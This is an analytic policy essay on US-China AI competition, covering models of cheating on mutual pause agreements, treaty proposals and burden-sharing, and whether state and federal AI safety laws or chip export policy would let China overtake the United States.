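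These results are relevant to Anthropic's claim that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A longer lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it probably also raises the share of control the leader expects from a race, which makes the follower less willing to cooperate. Gan's numbers don't show which effect is larger.

The dates are not very reliable, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. A 32% chance of detection also leaves a determined cheater with a 68% chance of success. In the model, a government that would accept only a 10% chance of successful cheating would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring at the start, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. A follower that cheats also may not gain a lasting advantage. In the simulation, it overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on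 schedule in month 36 and still reaches the most advanced systems first. The cheating matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

The threat to restart may also be empty. When Gan replaces the game's assumed risks with the much higher ones from the simulation, a race is so dangerous early on that the leader would rather wait than restart. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

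### Who would lose ground under the proposals?

Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead. In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to regulate together, at a time when American analysts still insist that China would gain an advantage if the United States slowed down alone. Existing companies continue to train models, but only in data centers that both countries monitor. The countries set a shared limit on how capable the models may be and raise it together. Development pauses in 2035, when models are about as capable as the best human experts, and resumes in 2040.

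The ceiling is the same for both countries, but the leader reaches it first and has to wait while the follower catches up. After that, both move together. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a reason for China to sign, because China is currently losing the race and "an enforced tie would be in their favor". That reasoning is plausible, but it also explains why an American president might refuse. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter praised a "China-empowering critique" of Plan A and asked how negotiators could reach a deal that preserves the current balance of power. Beijing could reasonably regard such a deal as a way to keep China behind.

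Plan A also addresses relative economic gains. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, after ten years America's would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start. The plan therefore restricts AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor. This goes well beyond safety rules, but it follows from the same concern. A country that accepted equal limits on its AI models would still worry if its rival got far more economic growth from them.

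The project's Daniel Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. One rule on his list would reserve 80% of computing for customers and 20% for research and development. If American companies currently spent half of their computing on research, this would slow them by about 37% under the square-root rule. In the constant-speed version of Gan's equations, a six-month American lead would settle at about five months while the United States acted alone, and would return to six if Chinese companies slowed by the same percentage.

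The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes more away from both countries. It would ban frontier training and research, and is meant to last until AI can be developed safely, possibly for decades. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, and China the chance to close it. The treaty would also make China an equal member of the two-country council that governs it, regardless of the gap in capability. That is a further concession by the United States and probably one of the treaty's main attractions for China.

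Sheehan's own proposal, "AI safety in parallel", requires much less. Each country would make its own safety rules because it believes they serve its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and scientists would exchange information on new threats and on how to test for dangerous abilities. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Neither country would have to stop anything, so the gap would hardly change, except that American experts would probably teach more about frontier testing than they learned.

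Sheehan's rule of thumb for sharing is that Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Sheehan also rules out trading safety promises for looser chip controls, because a country that adopts safety measures as a half-hearted concession won't carry them out well. That is a good reason, but without such a trade China gets no compensation for the disadvantage it complains about most. The proposal is the easiest to start but has the smallest effect on the race itself, and Sheehan acknowledges that it may not be enough.

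### How negotiators could even out the burden

Governments could set computing limits in proportion to each country's existing stock, or somewhere between that and equality. In Gan's constant-speed equations, if both countries are equally good at research, a follower that copies the leader would settle about five months behind with a limit of ten American chips for each Chinese one. With four to one, it would settle a little under four months behind, and with one to one the gap would eventually close. Negotiators could therefore begin at a ratio close to today's and move it toward equality on fixed dates. Japan's experience suggests that a ratio without such dates becomes harder to defend as the weaker country grows stronger.

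**Phased duties.** The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply with its first controls. An AI agreement could give a follower more time to build testing laboratories, though a long delay would be dangerous if its models advanced quickly. Governments could also lower a computing threshold every year as algorithms improve. If the threshold fell by a factor of three each year, it would cover a Chinese model that reached American capability seven months later using 53% as much computing. Scher and colleagues suggest phasing in the whole treaty, starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions as political will grows.

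A country will more readily accept a treaty whose burden is uncertain if it can leave when the burden turns out to be unfair. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* looked at treaties including START, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and the Washington Naval Treaty. They mainly set out what happens when one country wants to leave, and none named conditions under which the whole treaty would end. For AI, the paper recommends a fixed term, during which a new organization works out when development can safely resume, with withdrawal allowed only in extraordinary circumstances. It suggests four months' notice, based on the fastest time in which a company has built a frontier data center. Most of the 86 agreements it compares require longer notice.

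An exit clause also favors the country with more chips, because it can restart faster once the notice expires. A short notice period therefore favors the United States, while a long one gives a cheating country more time to prepare. Gan suggests that a longer agreement could instead use detection standards that tighten over time or an earlier scheduled restart. Astral Codex Ten also argues for finishing the work within a decade or two, since rival governments seldom keep such agreements for much longer. START and its successor lasted a few decades before they collapsed.

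The leader loses little by sharing a method that makes a system safer without making it much more capable. The follower saves research time, and both become less likely to cause a cross-border disaster. In Gan's simulation, matched safety research cuts the remaining chance of catastrophe by 22% in a 12-month mutual pause and by 39% in a 24-month one, without changing how quickly the follower could catch up by cheating. Methods that raise both safety and capability are harder to share, and governments would need scientists from both countries to judge which kind each method is.

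## Does the argument that regulation lets China win hold up?

Washington and Beijing have signed no agreement to share the burden of AI safety rules, so the rules that Congress and the states are debating would fall mainly on American companies. Opponents often argue that such rules would let China win. That argument is strong against requiring American companies alone to stop research for a year, but weak against the safety laws that California and New York have passed, which cost the largest developers very little. It is harder to judge for the stricter rules that Congress may take up in 2027 and for rules on how hospitals, schools and businesses use AI.

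### Who has used the argument, and against what?

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". A year later his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website opposing California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

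In 2025 the debate moved to state AI laws in general. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that uncoordinated state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December President Trump pursued the same goal with an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

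On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Trump rejected the idea. He said the United States was ahead of China and that whoever wins AI wins, the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). On 8 October Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, argued that a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind. "China's not going to stop," he said, as MeriTalk reported. But Guthrie also opposed doing nothing, and wanted Congress to deal with specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and to make developers keep a "kill switch" for systems that go out of control.

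People have used the argument that regulation lets China win to oppose a testing requirement, a decade of state lawmaking and a worldwide pause. These would slow American companies by very different amounts, so someone can accept the argument against the pause and reject it against the testing requirement.

### What Amodei conceded

Amodei wants stricter safety rules, but he has accepted more of the China argument than many of its critics do. In an interview with ChinaTalk shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, he said the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down was "absolutely correct."

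He then explained how a country might slow down anyway. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its own systems safe and still lead by a year and a half. It would have no time to spare if the two countries were level. He thought export controls on chips were the best way to create a lead, because they hold China back without making American companies hurry.

How much a safety delay raises the risk of falling behind depends on the size of the lead. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the United States leads by seven months today and that, when the lead matters most, it could be up to 12 months shorter or longer, with every value in that range equally likely. The United States then has a 21% chance of being behind. If it spends six months on safety and loses all six from its lead, the chance rises to 46%. With a two-year lead and the same uncertainty, the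 chance is zero with or without the delay.

Amodei's concession is about slowing down, but he didn't claim that every safety law slows developers or say how much any particular one does. He also pointed out that a law can bind OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI together, so that none gains an advantage over the others, whereas no authority can bind the United States and China in the same way.

Amodei has kept to this position since. At Davos in January 2026 he said the United States couldn't slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). In his September essay he proposed slowing down, but, at least in the near term, only as far as the lead of the US and its allies allows. He said any deal with China would need strict verification. He also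 asked Washington to ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Beijing's hostile reaction was predictable, since he had invited China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to cut off its supply of chips. Amodei told CNN that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge of the technology, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*.

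### Where do the federal bills stand in December 2026?

At the start of December, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI. In June a bipartisan House group proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

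The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would cover only developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Their duties would grow with their size and include independent audits, reports of serious incidents and regular assessments of catastrophic risk. Obernolte said the bill would keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

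Trahan is now rewriting it. The outline she published on 19 November would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does, but would override weaker state laws. It would also require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and to have it audited. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

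Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. Guthrie and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, hoped to pass a narrow bill before then, such as Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, though Lieu doubted that a comprehensive package could pass. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, a Utah Republican lawmaker wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and the head of a privacy group did not expect one.

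A measure that targets China directly may have the best prospects. Lawmakers want to use the annual defense bill to limit chip exports, and House leaders of both parties support the idea.

### The argument as four premises

"Regulation lets China win" is a conclusion, and it follows only if four claims are true of the rule in question.

| Premise | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The rules slow American developers | They delay research, or take money and chips away from it, by more than the companies' own safety work already does |
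| China isn't slowed as much | Chinese developers have no similar duties on research, and they keep progressing when American companies slow down |
| The difference changes who leads | The lead is short enough that the lost time puts China in front at a moment when being in front matters |
| The loss outweighs the safety gained | The added chance of China leading, multiplied by how bad that would be, exceeds the cut in the chance of disaster, multiplied by how bad the disaster would be |

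A one-year halt to American research clearly meets the first condition, so the dispute over it is mostly about the other three. It is doubtful that laws requiring companies to publish documents and run tests meet even the first.

### What do the frontier laws require, and what do they cost?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the two main state laws on frontier models. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) describes what they have in common. The table lists both laws alongside three proposals.

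| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish a safety policy and the rules for what their models may do; test for abilities that could cause mass casualties; tell the government about dangerous results and incidents; don't punish whistleblowers; disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Largely the same, according to Alexander |
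| HB 286 (Utah) | Died in the state Senate | Publish a safety plan, and a child-protection plan for large chatbots; report incidents within 15 days; let whistleblowers sue |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | In the House, under revision | Describe each model, manage risks, undergo independent audits, report incidents |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | In the House | Keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down a system; report incidents; preserve records |

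None of the listed duties in the two state laws makes a company wait for permission before it trains or releases a model. The nominal delay is therefore close to zero, and complying mainly takes staff, computing power and management time.

Alexander estimated the cost of testing from the yearly budgets of two nonprofits that run similar tests, which he put at about $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. Allowing for higher salaries, he assumed that OpenAI would pay $25 million. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People who had worked at AI companies told him that the larger burdens would be complexity, staff and delay, and they suggested a figure ten times higher, or about 1% of training costs.

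He then allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, which he expected to be outside audits and chips that report their location, bringing the total to 1–2%. If the United States starts with a ten-to-one advantage in computing power, a 2% increase in cost reduces it to $10/1.02 \approx 9.8$ to one, and a 1% increase reduces it to 9.9. Under the square-root rule from Gan's model, 2% less computing slows research by about 1%, or three to four days a year.

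Two years earlier, the absolute costs were much smaller. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimated that a good set of pre-release tests would cost around $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. Claudia Wilson worked for the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for mandatory testing. The center's own report, *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), put the cost below 0.5% of upfront training costs.

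Wilson expected testing to shrink as a share of training costs as those costs grew. Alexander's estimate suggests that it hasn't. His testing cost is about a hundred times hers, but his training cost is also more than a hundred times larger, so the share is still around 0.1%. The estimates also differ in scope, since hers covers one set of tests and his covers a year of an organization's work.

These estimates are good enough to show that the direct cost is small, but they are less useful on delay. Wilson's figure leaves delay out, and Alexander's comes from a few informal conversations and expresses it as a percentage of money. A developer that must wait a month for a test result can't recover that month by spending more, even if the test is cheap. This weakness hardly matters for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because, as Alexander describes them, neither has a waiting period, but it would matter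 a great deal for a law that did.

By the estimate given earlier, OpenAI's voluntary monitoring could slow its research by nearly 5%, about five times the slowdown from Alexander's 2%. Because OpenAI already chose to do this monitoring, a law requiring it would slow the company little further and could slow less careful rivals too.

### Friction, and the rules that come later

Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but rejected the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that a company can't separate safety work from the rest of its work and find the full cost in a budget, because engineers have to wait for reviewers, managers have to settle disagreements, and everybody tries fewer things. He called this coordination friction. His example was Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000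 employees, or 2.5%. Krishnan thought the strain on the business was much greater than that.

Most people who have worked in a large company will recognize this friction, though Krishnan accepted that the lawyers probably prevent enough trouble to be worth having. His objection matters more if the friction is large, but he didn't measure it. If a 2% direct cost slowed research by 10%, the company would lose 1.2 months a year, about ten times what Alexander's figures imply. How much a follower would gain from that delay depends on how much of its progress comes from copying.

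California's SB 53 first applied in 2026, and that year offers a little evidence. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The two companies attributed the interruptions they described to their own security incidents, their own safety tests and a federal export order, not to SB 53. Nobody knows how fast they would have moved without the law, but if it had slowed them enough to worry about, we should have seen some complaints.

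Krishnan also worried that brilliant 22-year-olds may not want to work for a company that spends its time on compliance. A commenter with many friends in the field disagreed, saying most of them want to build advanced AI with some care and many had moved to Anthropic.

Krishnan's second main objection, that regulation tends to grow, has held up better. He pointed to finance after 2008 and aviation after the attacks of September 2001, and argued that the current cost of a law understates its eventual cost. Alexander had expected the next demands to be audits and chip tracking. Within a year Congress had a bill that included audits, and a rewrite that would extend them to self-improving AI. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wanted the government to be able to halt deployment of dangerous models. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that politics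 moves far too slowly for AI. A summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), reports that he wanted compulsory outside testing modeled on aviation's, with the government able to block unsafe releases. A government that can block a release can also delay one, so Alexander's extra 1% looks too low for this kind of law.

Regulatory demands have also shrunk. Utah's bill died after the White House called it "unfixable", and Colorado repealed the strictest parts of its own AI law. Alexander also answered the worry that regulation will grow, arguing that a small rule now could prevent one written in panic after an accident. The stricter proposals of 2026 did follow a series of accidents. Even without a federal law on frontier AI, the government used export controls in June to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. It's hard to say whether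 an established testing procedure would have prevented that order, but it would have given officials another option.

Some safety rules may even help the United States stay ahead. A law that makes companies report how they protect unreleased models can make Chinese theft harder, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Krishnan doubted that the reporting law would preserve the lead, because companies already guard models worth billions of dollars and he didn't believe that China makes progress by stealing them. His objection doesn't apply to chip tracking, because smuggled chips help China whether or not it steals models.

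### Rules on everyday use

Alexander divides the contest into computing power, models and applications, and thinks China is most likely to win on applications. In his example, America's smarter model answers questions in a data center while China's slightly weaker one runs factories, schools and drones. A law that makes American businesses reluctant to use AI could therefore do more damage than one that adds 1% to the cost of a training run.

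Alexander thought Colorado's 2024 AI Act was such a law. It required institutions that used AI to make decisions, such as schools, hospitals and employers, to assess every year whether the AI might discriminate. They also had to tell the people affected about the system and let them appeal. OpenAI could easily comply with such rules, but a small clinic might decide not to use AI, and a start-up selling to small clinics might never launch. He conceded that nobody can measure this effect in computing power and that an advantage in chips may not make up for it.

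According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado's governor has since signed a replacement law, based mainly on giving notice, on 14 May 2026, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it dropped many important safety and testing requirements. So the best example of a rule that could have slowed everyday use of AI no longer exists in the form that worried Alexander.

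Krishnan cited Colorado's law as proof that rules on models already affect applications. But the duties Alexander described fell on institutions that use AI, so the law is poor evidence about SB 53, whose duties fall on developers. Krishnan's broader point is that "AI regulation" covers very different laws, and he also cites a Washington law on deepfakes, a California law on disclosing training data and a Utah law that makes chatbots identify themselves.

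The industry's main complaint is the number of state laws. State legislatures considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its economist estimated that a single federal standard would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules hit small businesses hardest and may drive some services out of some states. That is a reasonable argument for one national rule, but it has no bearing on how strict the rule should be.

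Safety rules might also encourage adoption. Wilson cited surveys from around 2024 in which only 39% of Americans said they would currently trust AI at work, and 96% agreed that principles of trustworthy AI mattered for trust. Airline passengers rely on other people's tests instead of inspecting the plane themselves, and she expected AI users to do the same. Tests for dangers to the user could plausibly encourage adoption in this way, but this is less plausible for tests of whether a model could help design a biological weapon.

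### When would lost time change who leads?

The claim that American regulation would slow China less than the US is partly true. Few Chinese rules slow research, so a new American rule on research would mostly have no Chinese equivalent. But Chinese developers that rely on copying American work would also lose some speed.

American politicians can also make this claim truer by repeating it. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that America's new AI Action Plan opened by announcing a race for global dominance, which made it very hard for Chinese advocates to argue for guardrails. Alexander expects American safety measures to have the opposite effect, giving Chinese advocates more room. Neither effect has been large enough to measure.

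Whether a delay changes who leads depends on what the countries are leading in. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that a slightly better frontier model doesn't automatically produce military domination, and that the race argument neglects manufacturing, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances as sources of power. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

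Krishnan sketched a decision tree, with help from Anthropic's Claude, that shows when the China argument works. He calls the result a disaster if AI begins improving itself rapidly, the race is close and the rules slow American companies. If progress is gradual, the rules do real harm when applications decide the contest and the rules obstruct everyday use. They do small but real harm when models decide the contest and China can catch up. The rules therefore do harm at three of the tree's eight endings and little or none at the other five. Krishnan nonetheless thought that Alexander's case worked only in a few areas of the tree, presumably because the endings aren't equally likely. He doesn't claim that the tree is accurate.

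Both writers rely on guesses about what China wants. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, and its latest five-year plan promises only to explore ways of developing it, according to Transformer. If Beijing is aiming mostly at factories and services, a delay of a few weeks at the leading American labs won't decide the outcome. Krishnan finds this too convenient. DeepSeek's founder has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government has often moved large amounts of money quickly when it saw an opportunity, so its lack of interest today is weak evidence of what it will do in 2028.

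Even rapid self-improvement may not give a lasting advantage to the first to reach it. A commenter on Krishnan's post argued that a leader whose AI is a million times more capable may still be only a few months ahead, and that a rival who starts later but improves faster could overtake it. The leader could prevent this, for example by buying up the world's chips, but the outcome would then depend on what it does in those few months.

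The last premise compares the danger of China leading with the danger of a catastrophe. With the made-up uncertainty used above, losing a week of the lead raises the chance of being behind by about one percentage point, and losing a month raises it by about four. If China leading would be as bad as a catastrophe, a rule that shortens the lead by a week is worth having when it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one point. If China leading would be half as bad, the threshold is half a point. SB 53 probably shortens the lead by less than a week, but there is no good estimate of how much it reduces the chance of catastrophe.

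Krishnan argues that how much losing to China would matter depends on how powerful AI becomes. If AI stays an ordinary technology, he writes, "Losing means we're Europe", which is unpleasant but bearable. If it becomes something close to a god, losing is permanent. But a catastrophe caused by an American company would then be just as permanent. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of power. Very powerful AI would therefore make both the lead and safety more valuable, so the prospect of it doesn't settle which should come first.

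The military part of the argument is easier to rebut when the rule requires testing before public release. Security agencies can use a model before the public does, as Wilson notes, so a delay in the public launch needn't delay them. But a rule that stopped training would affect the military too.

### Chip exports as a yardstick

Alexander compares the cost of safety laws with the effect of selling or smuggling chips to China. The estimates of how much computing power each country would add in 2026 come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much. If the US government allowed sales of advanced chips on the terms then under discussion, the United States would add about 1.7 times as much, and in one scenario with aggressive exports,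 China would add more than the United States.

Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. His figures can be converted into months if multiplying computing power by a given factor always adds the same amount of time to the lead. The conversion is rough, and the chip rows describe what each country adds in one year, so the full loss would occur only if those ratios lasted.

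| Change | American advantage before | American advantage after | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laws add 2% to training costs | 10 | 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Ten rules that each add 10% | 10 | 5 | 4 to 7 months |
| Smuggling continues | 31 | 10 | 6 to 12 months |
| Washington allows sales of advanced chips | 10 | 1.7 | 9 to 18 months |

On these numbers, chip sales would shorten the US lead by almost ninety times as much as the safety laws would. Alexander puts that lead at one to two years, but Chinese models were four to eight months behind in recent tests. If ten times the computing power is worth about seven months of progress, every figure in the last column shrinks, but the comparison between the rows stays the same.

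The second row is the bad case that Alexander raises, in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and ten such rules accumulate. That would do damage on the same scale as smuggling. He answers that anyone this worried about small losses should start with the chips. This is fair advice about priorities, but a country that loses six months to smuggling still has reason to avoid losing another four to regulation.

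Closing the loopholes would be cheap by comparison. Alexander estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security spends about $50 million a year enforcing the chip controls, only twice what he assumed a single company would spend on safety tests.

The best case for selling chips to China assumes a long contest. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than push China into building its own, and he defines winning as a world that runs on American technology. On this view, each chip sold also takes business from Huawei, which needs customers to improve. Alexander's forecast gives some support to the worry about China's own chips, since he expects China to have more computing power than the United States after about 2035, with much cheaper chips. If AI spreads through the economy over 20 years, keeping China's chip industry weak could be worth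 a smaller American lead today.

Alexander thinks that Beijing would buy American chips and keep developing its own, because it can order its companies to do both and has always wanted independence. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up on chips within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030, when Huawei's chips would still be far behind.

Supporters of chip sales also argue that shortages train Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Alexander found no sign that Chinese models need less computing than American ones of the same quality. He reports that people who make this argument lose their enthusiasm when he asks whether America should adopt safety laws a hundred times stricter so that its own engineers learn efficiency too.

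Someone can favor selling chips to China and still worry that regulation helps China. If they expect a long contest, they could support chip sales, oppose rules that slow everyday adoption, and ignore the few days lost to SB 53. It is harder to argue both that chip sales are acceptable because the contest will take decades and that a testing law is harmful because every week counts.

American policy on chip exports to China has wavered. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centers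 abroad. The 1.7-to-one case hasn't happened, but by approving these sales, the government that warned against losing to China came much closer to causing it than any safety law could have.

### Who gains from each side of the argument?

Transformer makes a good case that the China argument serves the industry. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz paid for some of the campaigns above. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In its submission for the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started a huge secret AI project, and one of them later concluded that the claim was "just being used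 as a sales pitch".

Transformer discloses its own interests. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned about global catastrophic risks and closely linked to Anthropic.

In September 2026, Sacks replied to Amodei that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow themselves down if they really thought their models were dangerous. According to Guancha, he added that giving up some performance for reliability was worthwhile in itself. If he is right about that, a moderate performance tax shouldn't worry an American company, and the first premise is somewhat weaker.

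The opposite charge is that safety rules protect large incumbents from smaller rivals. A fixed cost does this because it takes a larger share of a smaller budget. Alexander's $25 million of testing is a thousandth of a $25 billion training run but a tenth of a $250 million one. Anthropic favors regulation and would benefit if smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a cynical reading of Amodei's September essay as marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public, but chooses to take Amodei at his word. Amodei's proposed chip controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and they would cost Anthropic little because it doesn't sell chips.

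Two facts weaken this charge for the frontier laws. The large incumbents disagree with each other, and Meta would be unlikely to spend money fighting rules that protected it. The bills also exempt most small companies. Utah's applied only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. Wilson adds that the cost of training already keeps small companies out of this market.

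The argument that regulation lets China win is stronger for rules on everyday use of AI, because start-ups lack the lawyers that large companies have to handle 50 different state laws. Congress could help start-ups by setting one national rule for ordinary AI products, without weakening the duties on the few developers that train frontier models.
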